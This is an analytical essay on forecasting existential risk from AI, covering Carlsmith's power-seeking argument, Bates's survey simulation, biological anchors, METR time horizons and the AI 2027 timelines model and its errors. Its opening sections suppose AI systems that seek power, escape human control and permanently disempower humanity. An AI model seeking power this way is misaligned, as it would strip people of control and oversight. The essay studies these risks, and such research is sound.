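Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a probability for every step of his argument. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand, with reasonable accuracy, what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith asked whether the following would all be true by 2070:

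| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
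| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises were true, so multiplying them is correct even if the premises are strongly related. The Uncertain Future also multiplied probabilities for brain-like AI, but this was correct only if hardware and neuroscience were independent.

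The two 40% figures lower the total most. On the third premise, Carlsmith expected perfectly safe systems to be very hard to build, but he was much less sure that it would be hard to build systems that behaved well in the situations they met. Testing might reveal many problems in advance, and companies would have reasons not to use a system they distrusted. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than the defeat of humanity. People might well react to damage on that scale before it got worse.

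In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note announcing the change gave no new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had reconsidered. He had never claimed much precision. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

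Other researchers also used Carlsmith's argument as a list of claims to check. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches his premises to the claims it examines and adds a precondition that some systems will know they are AIs and know whether they are still in training.

### Do long chains bias the answer?

Many readers thought that an argument of this form would give too low a probability. One reason is that people avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't give a six-step argument more than 53%, or a ten-step argument more than 35%, however strong the evidence. Another is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. By the fifth premise, the reader should be picturing a world in which misaligned AIs have already done a trillion dollars of damage, but may still be picturing the present one.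 Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy.

Carlsmith tested for this bias by shortening his argument to three premises. He assigned probabilities of 65% to the systems being possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to catastrophe following from that. The product is 4.6%, close to his original estimate. He also rewrote the premises as statements that things would go well. These tests are weak because he already knew his first answer and was trying to be consistent with it. He doubted that they did much to remove the bias.

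His better reply, repeated in an online discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, was that not dividing an argument into steps can hide how much it requires. Someone who gives a single number for an AI takeover may forget that people must first build the AI, put it to use and then fail to stop it. This is the conjunction fallacy again. It makes the number too high, but neither bias shows which method is better.

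Another criticism is that the chain leaves out some routes to disaster. Carlsmith agreed, and the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, also described his 5% as a lower bound. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second premise. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases. The higher estimate still excludes people who use AI to seize power for themselves, and AIs that cause a catastrophe without seeking power.

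Eli Lifland went further in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, arguing that the framing may bias people toward low estimates because it focuses on how to avoid a catastrophe instead of how to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares of MIRI similarly objected that if six separate things must go right, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, humanity has only a 26% chance of surviving. This is a different claim about what happens if nobody does anything special, not a reversal of Carlsmith's argument, since denying each of Carlsmith's premises in turn still gives a 5% risk.

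Critics of Soares's framing reply that humanity has usually muddled through its dangers without meeting any fixed list of conditions. Soares answers that many groups are trying to build advanced AI, and that a mistake by any one of them could be fatal. The disagreement therefore depends on whether small failures would come first and give people time to respond. If they would, a chain of steps to disaster is a reasonable model, but if the first serious failure is fatal, a list of things that must go right is more accurate.

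### MTAIR: a map of the disagreements

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project set out to show how such disagreements fit together. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (David Manheim, 2021) introduced it as a series of online posts, and a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in June 2022. The project extended an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Most nodes in the resulting diagram are questions on which researchers disagree, and an arrow from one question to another means that an answer to the first should change the probabilities for the second. The arrow need not represent a cause. For instance, the history of human evolution may be evidence about how suddenly AI will improve, even though it doesn't cause the improvement.

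One path through the map starts with whether advanced AI will act as an agent with goals of its own, which affects whether it would try to improve itself or design successors. That, together with whether it could succeed, affects how fast AI might improve, which in turn affects the chance of catastrophe. Other parts of the map cover the possible routes to high-level AI, the effects of safety research, and the ways people might lose control, including a sudden seizure of power by an AI and a gradual loss of control in which no AI seizes power. Two people who disagree about the overall risk can follow the arrows back to the question that divides them, as Bob and Jane could with The Uncertain Future, but the map covers many more questions.

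The group planned to ask experts for probabilities and calculate the results by Monte Carlo simulation. By 2022 it had a first version of the software that could accept these probabilities, but it had not filled in the whole map, so it could not report an overall probability of catastrophe. Filling in the map is a large task because, in a Bayes net, a yes-or-no question that depends on five other yes-or-no questions needs 32 probabilities, many for situations that no expert has considered.

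Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, later automated part of the process by using language models to turn written arguments, including Carlsmith's, into Bayes nets. This took minutes instead of weeks, though with some errors. Automation of this kind makes it easier to record what people have written, but it can't supply probabilities that nobody has thought about.

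### A version that readers could change

In 2023 members of the project built a much smaller model that did have numbers, described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. They built it in Analytica, a program that draws influence diagrams and calculates with them, and put it online. Visitors used six sliders to set a probability for each of Carlsmith's premises, and saw the product of the six. Visitors could also give some weight to broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe had been wrong.

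Visitors could compare their answers with those of reviewers whom Open Philanthropy had asked to assess Carlsmith's argument. The reviewers' median estimate was 9.15%, but their estimates varied very widely. A few had no total because they were reluctant to accept the six-part breakdown.

Participants in a workshop on the model found problems with its premises. The trillion dollars of damage did not fit scenarios in which an AI gains power quietly, by legal means or manipulation. The third premise was ambiguous because, even if safe systems are much harder to build, careful companies might still build some, and these could help defend against the dangerous ones. Anyone estimating the later premises has to average over worlds with and without such defenders, which few people can do in their heads.

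The model could also replace each slider setting with a distribution fitted to the spread of the reviewers' answers, then draw the six answers independently many times. Half of the resulting totals were below 1%, and a tenth were above 15%. The median total was far below the reviewers' median of 9.15%, even though both came from the same answers. An economist had already used this effect to argue that the risk from AI was much lower than most people in the field believed.

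### Bates's simulated worlds

Bates (2022) made this argument in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a competition run by the charitable Future Fund. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's premises, but asked about the risk if someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), with no 2070 deadline. Bates also asked separately about an AI that escapes human control and one that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe.

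Bates then simulated 5,000 worlds. For each one, a spreadsheet randomly picked one respondent's answer to each of the six questions and multiplied the six answers. The risk was below 3% in about half of the worlds and 50% or more in about 5% of them.

Low results are common because a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, so a low number in any of the six draws makes the result low.

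To summarize the worlds, Bates used a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. Bates applied it to the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and converted the answer back into a probability. The result was 1.6%. The same survey gives very different figures if it is summarized in other ways:

| Calculation | Risk |
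| --- | --- |
| Average answer when respondents gave the overall risk directly | 23.2% |
| Product of the six average answers, using geometric means of odds | 18.7% |
| Product of the six average answers, using ordinary averages | 9.74% |
| Ordinary average of the 5,000 worlds | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of the odds in the 5,000 worlds | 1.6% |

The table shows that the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of averages, although Bates presented it as the effect of taking uncertainty seriously. Geometric means of odds give great weight to answers close to 100%, which raises the averages for the separate questions. In the simulated worlds, most of the products are small, so the same method gives great weight to results close to zero. With ordinary averages throughout, the simulation makes almost no difference, and the gap between 9.74% and 9.65% probably comes from missing answers in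 the survey.

### Why a bet needs the ordinary average

Suppose there is an equal chance that the risk of some event is 0.1% or 30%. The geometric mean of these two probabilities is 1.7%, or 2.0% if calculated from the odds as Bates did. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 15%.

Someone who has to place a single bet should use 15%. Across 2,000 such situations, the event would happen about once in the 1,000 where the risk is 0.1% and about 300 times in the 1,000 where it is 30%. That is 301 out of 2,000, or about 15%. A person who sold tickets paying $1 if the event happens, at 1.7 cents each, would lose about 13 cents per ticket on average.

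The geometric mean of probabilities also breaks the laws of probability. The chance that the event does not happen is either 99.9% or 70%, and the geometric mean of those is 84%, which adds up to only 85% with the 1.7%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead fixes this, but the resulting 2.0% is still a bad price for the bet.

A smaller example shows how uncertainty about each condition affects the estimated risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent conditions, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. There are then four equally likely cases, with risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The overall risk is their average, 25%, the same as if each condition had a probability of 50%. But the uncertainty lowers the median risk from 25% to 9% and raises the worst case to 81%.

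If survival requires two conditions, with the same uncertainty about each, the median risk becomes 91% and the average 75%. The uncertainty now makes the typical world look more dangerous. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* uses this reversal to show that being less certain is no reason to feel safer.

Bates had borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of alien civilizations. The method suits that puzzle because the probability that there are no alien civilizations depends on the whole spread of possible numbers. If there is an equal chance of 10 billion civilizations and of none, the average is 5 billion, but finding none would still be unsurprising. The risk of catastrophe, however, is already a probability, and combining its possible values requires only their average.

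The geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers are opinions rather than possible worlds. If several equally well-informed people estimate the chance of the same event, the geometric mean of their odds is a reasonable way to combine them. Bates thought either average could be defended and cared more about the full distribution. But the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world depends on treating the 5,000 results as possible worlds, and the overall risk is then their arithmetic mean.

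The 1.6% figure is a poor summary even of the respondents' opinions, because nearly all of them put the overall risk higher. When Bates removed the lowest tenth of the estimates, the figure rose to about 7%, so it depended heavily on a few very optimistic answers.

Mixing the respondents' answers creates another problem, the same one as with Bostrom and Goertzel. For any two uncertain quantities x and y,

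E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the average and the covariance, cov, is positive if x and y tend to be high together. If the reasons to expect that alignment is hard are also reasons to expect that people can't contain a misaligned AI, the true average is higher than the one from independent draws. In the example with two conditions, perfect correlation leaves only the worlds with risks of 1% and 81%, and the average rises from 25% to 41%. Bates acknowledged that the method was "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

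### What the spread is still useful for

The spread of possible risks matters when people can learn more before acting. In the earlier example, the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, which averages about 15%. Without more information, it is worth taking a precaution that removes the risk entirely but does as much harm as a 5% risk of catastrophe. If research could first reveal which risk is real, people would need the precaution only in the 30% case, and the average harm would fall from the equivalent of a 5% risk to about 2.6%. If the risk were known to be 15%, the research would have no value because people would take the precaution anyway.

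On this basis, Bates recommended spending more to find out whether the risk is high or low, and preparing a separate plan for each case. Judging by the survey, the most useful question to investigate is whether a misaligned AI could gain enough power to defeat humanity, because the answers to it best distinguished simulated high-risk worlds from low-risk ones. Respondents also disagreed on this question, with self-described experts giving an average answer of 76% and the whole group 57%.

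But differences of opinion don't necessarily reflect facts that research could reveal. Two people may both give a 50% chance of survival in Bates's survey. One thinks the outcome depends on luck that nobody can predict. The other thinks alignment is either easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance, and can't tell which. Research could help the second person a great deal and the first hardly at all. To estimate the value of research, a survey would have to ask people how much they expect research to change their answers.

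### Which of the models contain dates

None of these models produces a distribution over dates, as The Uncertain Future did:

| Model | Treatment of time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASI-PATH (2016) | None | Diagram without probabilities |
| Baum and colleagues (2017) | None | One total, for illustration |
| Carlsmith (2021) | A single deadline, 2070 | One total |
| MTAIR (2022) | Planned estimates of when high-level AI arrives | Map without an overall probability |
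| Bates (2022) | None; assumes that someone invents AGI | A spread of totals |
| Analytica model (2023) | A deadline that users keep in mind | One total, or a spread of totals |

A 5% risk by 2070 could fall mostly in the 2030s or mostly in the 2060s, and the argument for delaying AI may be quite different in each case. Carlsmith gives a 65% chance that the systems become possible by 2070 and an overall risk of 5.1%, which implies a risk of about 8% if they do become possible by then. A reader who gave them a 40% chance of becoming possible by 2035 could multiply 8% by 40% and get a risk of about 3% from systems that arrive by then. That calculation assumes that early systems are no more dangerous than late ones, although an early arrival would leave less time for safety research. It also requires a forecast of when the systems will arrive, which Carlsmith took from other work at Open Philanthropy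 and from expert opinion.

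## Dating advanced AI from computing power and test results, 2020–2025

Carlsmith's date for powerful AI drew on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation asked Cotra in 2020 when human-level AI would arrive, and described her report as informal. She forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Using a method called biological anchors, she estimated from brains and evolution how much computation training such an AI would take, and then when a developer could afford it.

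### Biological anchors

A modern AI learns through training, which Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* compares to a massive amount of trial and error. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Cotra first asked how many operations it would take to train a transformative AI using only 2020 algorithms.

Her lowest anchor is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, which is about 10²⁴ operations over the first 30 years if the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ a second. The highest is all the computation that nervous systems performed over the whole of animal evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most of the weight to estimates between these two, for training a neural network about as powerful as the brain. Those estimates depend on how long the AI must act before anyone can tell whether it did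 well. A trial that lasts weeks takes about a million times more computation than one that lasts a second.

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. The resulting distribution over the number of operations needed spans many orders of magnitude.

Three trends then make a given training run easier to afford: better algorithms reduce the computation needed, chips get cheaper, and companies spend more. The table uses rates close to Cotra's. Chips and algorithms each improve twofold every two and a half years from 2020, and spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, starting at $1 billion in 2025. The last column is effective compute, the product of the other three.

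| Year | Operations per dollar | Spending | Gain from algorithms since 2020 | Effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 times | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $6 billion | 16 times | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
| 2035 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 64 times | 1.3 × 10³¹ |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $181 billion | 256 times | 1.2 × 10³³ |

If transformative AI needs 10³⁴ operations with 2020 algorithms, a developer can afford it in 2042. To get a distribution over dates, Cotra calculated the probability, for each year, that the effective compute available would meet the requirement. In her version, the trends also eventually slow, and the median date was 2050.

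Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were still very much in flux and that she had concentrated on the structure. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wrote on *Cold Takes* that her method was the best available but had little history behind it compared with, say, climate modeling.

### How the hardware test changed after 2009

The Uncertain Future also compared what a project could buy with what it needed, but it considered whether a project could afford a computer fast enough to *run* a brain-like AI, while Cotra considered whether a developer could afford to *train* one, which is far more demanding. A machine running at 10¹⁷ operations a second, the median requirement in the 2009 example, performs about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, so the 10³⁴ operations in the example above would take it about three billion years.

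Cotra also let the budget grow, which the 2009 program could not do, and let better algorithms reduce the amount of computation required. She dropped the separate condition for neuroscience, assuming that with enough computation, training would find a suitable design without anyone having to understand how it worked. Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach, arguing that the brain's use of computation is a poor guide to how much a machine built on different principles would need.

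Events have favored Cotra on this last change. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, concludes that her premises were impressively correct. AI kept improving as developers trained larger models with more computation, and developers were willing to pay for it. But the retrospective also considers her date about twenty years too late. That gap is measured against newer forecasts, since transformative AI had not arrived when the retrospective was published. The retrospective also notes that Cotra had already moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022.

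One input she misjudged was the speed of algorithmic progress. She assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years. In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that the computation needed for image recognition was halving about every nine months. Using that rate in the example, with nothing else changed, moves the date from 2042 to 2033.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten offered another explanation. Perhaps the answer had to sound reasonable, and if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, some other input would have changed to keep the date the same. There is no direct evidence for this, and the reader did not accuse anyone of deceit. But the risk exists in any model with many inputs set by judgment, and critics raised it again about the models of 2025.

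### AI that speeds up its own development

In Cotra's model, people do all the work until transformative AI arrives. Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, dropped this assumption in the Full Takeoff Model of 2023. He kept her way of estimating the training requirement but divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, which AIs take over gradually. A key input is the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of the tasks and one that can do them all.

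Suppose all research tasks take people the same amount of time, AIs do theirs almost instantly, and people move to the remaining tasks. Research then goes 1.25 times as fast when AIs can do 20% of the tasks, twice as fast at 50%, and ten times as fast at 90%, so most of the acceleration comes near the end. In practice the acceleration would be smaller, because researchers also have to wait for experiments, which need computers.

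Faster research produces better software, which increases effective compute and so lets AIs do more of the research. Whether this loop speeds up or dies down depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Davidson used a model from growth economics in which each doubling of cumulative research effort improves software by the same proportion. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software progress accelerates when each doubling of effort more than doubles software efficiency, and slows when the gain is smaller than that.

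GATE, which the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, puts more emphasis on the wider economy. In the model, output rises as AIs do more of the economy's work, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. GATE therefore calculates spending on AI from the returns investors can expect, whereas Cotra had to supply a spending schedule.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the dates that different models give for artificial general intelligence. Davidson's model, with his original settings, gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then both improved faster than he had expected. With new data for those two inputs and no change in structure, his model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier. GATE's median settings give 2034.

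These models all still depended on a guess about how much computation advanced AI would need, and comparisons with the brain left that uncertain by many orders of magnitude. By 2025, AI systems were good enough to test on real work, so forecasters could try to extrapolate from the test results instead.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published the most influential measurement in March 2025. It recorded how long skilled people took on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI systems released since 2019. For each system, it fitted an S-shaped curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the fitted success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon, defined the same way, is usually four or five times shorter.

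METR found that time horizons had grown exponentially:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start and T is the doubling time. From 2019 to 2025, T was about seven months. From 2024 onward it was closer to three and a half, though few systems had come out in that period. In March 2025 the best 80% horizon was 15 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An AI that could do tasks of one working month (160 hours) would need a little over nine more doublings. At seven months each, it would arrive in August 2030, and at three and a half months, in late 2027.

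AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a straight line like METR's a great place for a forecast to start. But getting from this line to a date for automated research takes several further assumptions. METR's tasks have clear instructions and usually an automatic way to check the answer, which much real work lacks. The people timed for comparison were competent but often unfamiliar with the code. On problems from METR's own software, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular staff, so a one-month horizon may correspond to much less than a month of work by someone who knows the code.

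METR will also find it hard to continue these measurements, because longer tasks cost more to create and time. When AXRP interviewed Lifland in 2026, the best 50% horizon was about 14 hours, and AIs had nearly exhausted METR's set of tasks.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which accompanied the scenario AI 2027, used METR's trend to estimate when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. This is narrower than transformative AI, so the date is not directly comparable with Cotra's.

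The simpler of their two methods extends the time-horizon trend. Each forecaster first estimated the 80% horizon a superhuman coder would need on tasks like METR's. Lifland's median was 10 working years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. The high figures allow for the gap between METR's tidy tasks and real projects. At the forecasters' median doubling time of four and a half months, going from the bottom of Lifland's range to the top would take about five years.

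They then had to decide whether the doubling time would stay the same. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, a 45% chance that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that doublings would get slower. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. With an initial doubling time T₀, the time needed for n doublings in the superexponential case is

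t = T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The choice matters more the further the horizon has to grow:

| Horizon needed | Doublings from March 2025 | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 working years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The model then makes smaller adjustments because a company needs a few months to make its AI fast and cheap enough, and because its internal AIs are somewhat ahead of those it has released. It makes a much larger adjustment for AI's help with AI research. Lifland estimated that AI multiplied the speed of algorithmic progress by about 1.1 in 2025, and that a superhuman coder would multiply it by 8.5. The model raised the multiplier gradually between the two, and applied it to only half of all progress, because the other half came from computing power.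 With every input at Lifland's median, the dates in the bottom row of the table become September 2028 and January 2027. The assumed help from AI therefore brings the date forward by more than two years in one case and more than a year in the other.

Lifland preferred the second method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the date when AIs match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about eight hours. The forecasters then estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace separated such an AI from a superhuman coder. Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch made a third estimate.

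| Remaining gap, median in months | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

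The table shows that FutureSearch expected AIs to master long tasks somewhat sooner than Lifland and Jurkovic did, but to struggle much more with complex codebases and vague instructions. FutureSearch also allowed more for unknown obstacles.

The simulation drew these gaps with a correlation of 0.7, so when one was large, the others tended to be large too. Independent draws, as in The Uncertain Future, would have made the range of dates too narrow.

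The forecasters obtained these medians and 80% ranges for the arrival of a superhuman coder:

| Forecast, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

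The last row gives an all-things-considered forecast, in which each forecaster adjusted the results for factors the models left out. All the forecasters moved their dates later. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, an article by FutureSearch's forecasters, warns that it is hard to consider every factor when forecasting with a model.

The models also assume that no war, pandemic or other large disaster occurs, and that neither governments nor companies deliberately slow AI down. Their dates, like the date for AI in The Uncertain Future, apply only to a world without such disruptions, so the actual chance of a superhuman coder by any given year is somewhat lower than they estimate.

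### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long examination of the model and its code. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. Rearranging the formula above gives the horizon as a function of time:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

Here α is the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the last, 10% in the model. The exponent is negative, so the horizon goes to infinity as t approaches T₀/α. With an initial doubling time of four and a half months, this happens after 45 months, at the end of 2028, whatever the value of H₀. Because α strongly affects the result, titotal was surprised that the forecasters had set it at exactly 10% in every simulation, with no uncertainty and little explanation.

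A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because about half the simulations did not use the superexponential curve. The lower start adds about 36 doublings. These take more than 13 years at a constant four and a half months each, but they delay Lifland's date by only eight months if each doubling is 10% faster than the last.

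titotal also ran the model backward to see whether it matched the past, a test called backcasting. Once AI's help with research was included, the superexponential curve with median settings fitted METR's earlier data badly. The constant-doubling curve was closer, though not a strong fit. By titotal's calculation, the model also implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster.

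For the second method, *Timelines Forecast* fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores but never used that curve in its simulation. The simulation instead used the forecasters' own ranges for the date when AIs would reach the required score, and these differed considerably from what the curve implied. A reader could easily have thought that the data determined the date.

METR's graph had only 11 data points, and titotal showed how little they settle. Each of these curves fits the data if one accepts a plausible story about which points matter:

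| Story | AI reaches Jurkovic's horizon | AI reaches Lifland's horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling is 20% faster than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with help from AI | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
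| Growth soon levels off | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of them and offered no date. The conclusion was that people should not base life decisions on such a model, and should look for plans that work however AI turns out.

### The reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and replied in full in December in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They agreed that many curves fit the data, but argued that people have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives, such as whether to start law school, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. Someone who refuses to give a date and carries on as normal is in effect assuming that advanced AI is far away.

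On the nanosecond test, they replied that the user had changed the starting horizon but should also have changed the initial doubling time. They think doublings get easier as the AI becomes more capable, not as time passes, so an AI with a much shorter horizon should start with a much longer doubling time. If the same curve is extended back to 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling takes about 16 years, and the superhuman coder arrives some 160 years later than from a 15-minute start. This answers the charge that the starting point is irrelevant, but the choice of curve matters as much as before.

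They had also become more confident that time horizons would grow superexponentially. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length should succeed at any of them, so its horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. They also expect AI to need fewer new skills at long horizons. Someone who can manage a hundred-year project can already plan, divide up work and correct mistakes, and needs to learn little more to manage a five-hundred-year one. By the time of the AXRP interview, Lifland gave superexponential growth a 90% chance.

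titotal had already raised a difficulty with this in an online exchange. On the median curve, the horizon rises from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, before counting any help from AI. Computing power, data and staff would hardly change in five weeks, so it is unclear what would cause such a jump. AI Futures Project would say that little extra is needed by then, but nobody has evidence about AIs at that level.

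Even if horizons must become infinite one day, growth could stay nearly exponential until shortly before then. Lifland tried to work out when the acceleration begins by estimating how hard various jumps in task length would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. They implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. By these estimates, the original 10% was too aggressive for short tasks and too cautious for very long ones. In the interview, Lifland said the two biggest limitations of the approach were the shape of this curve and the horizon that full automation of coding requires.

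Critics and defenders of the AI 2027 forecasts also disagreed about how closely a model should match the past. AI Futures Project gave backcasts limited weight because the measurements were few and noisy and a trend can change. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thought that titotal demanded too close a match in several places. This defense is fair for a curve that misses a few early points, but weaker for the research speedup, where the model's results contradicted its makers' own estimates and titotal turned out to have found a programming error.

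### The errors and their effects

The error was in how the model interpolated between its two estimates of how much AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress, 1.1 in 2025 and 8.5 with a superhuman coder. Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed (the multiplier minus 1), from 0.1 to 7.5, on a logarithmic scale. The halfway value would then be √(0.1 × 7.5) = 0.87, so progress would be 1.87 times as fast as without AI. The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. It therefore greatly exaggerated how much AIs well short of a superhuman coder would help researchers. When run backward, it also produced multipliers below 1, which would mean that AI tools had once slowed research down.

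Correcting this moved the time-horizon method's median about nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit past horizons much better, which AI Futures Project attributed largely to luck. With the correction, the constant-doubling curve fit the earliest horizons worse.

Another mistake had a larger effect. The original model assumed that if AI made software research twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast from then on. This ignores diminishing returns, because new ideas get harder to find. In Davidson's approach, progress depends on how many times cumulative research effort has doubled. Suppose that effort would double every three years without AI, and AI then permanently makes all research twice as productive. After ten years, the original model gives ten extra years of progress. With diminishing returns, the gain is 2.8 years, and it can never exceed three.

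Lifland corrected this in May 2025, after criticism from Peter Johnson, who also received $500. The update changed several other things at once:

| Change, May 2025 | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diminishing returns to software research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Superexponential growth becomes likelier at longer horizons | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
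| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| New forecast for the number of researchers | No change | 4 months later |
| New forecast for computing power | No change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | 1 month later | 1 month later |

The effects don't add up exactly, because Lifland estimated each one from a separate set of 5,000 simulations. Together, they moved the median from the time-horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029, and the median from the benchmarks-and-gaps method from December 2028 to March 2030. Correcting the interpolation error as well moved the time-horizon median to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 to about 30%, from about 55% originally.

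There were smaller mistakes too. Lifland's estimate of the time needed to make a capable AI fast and cheap confused the cost of running it with the number of copies a company could run. The same reasoning, done correctly, would have given 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data, but Lifland entered about seven months. AI Futures Project also circulated a graph with the scenario that showed a curve from a separate program, which had its own error, instead of the model's output.

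Some readers suspected that the forecasters had chosen inputs to support dates they already believed in. Lifland denied doing so deliberately but conceded that it had probably happened to some extent, and he agreed that having so many free inputs was a reason to distrust the model. But the model also sometimes changed the forecasters' views; Kokotajlo had moved his median later, to 2028, largely because of it.

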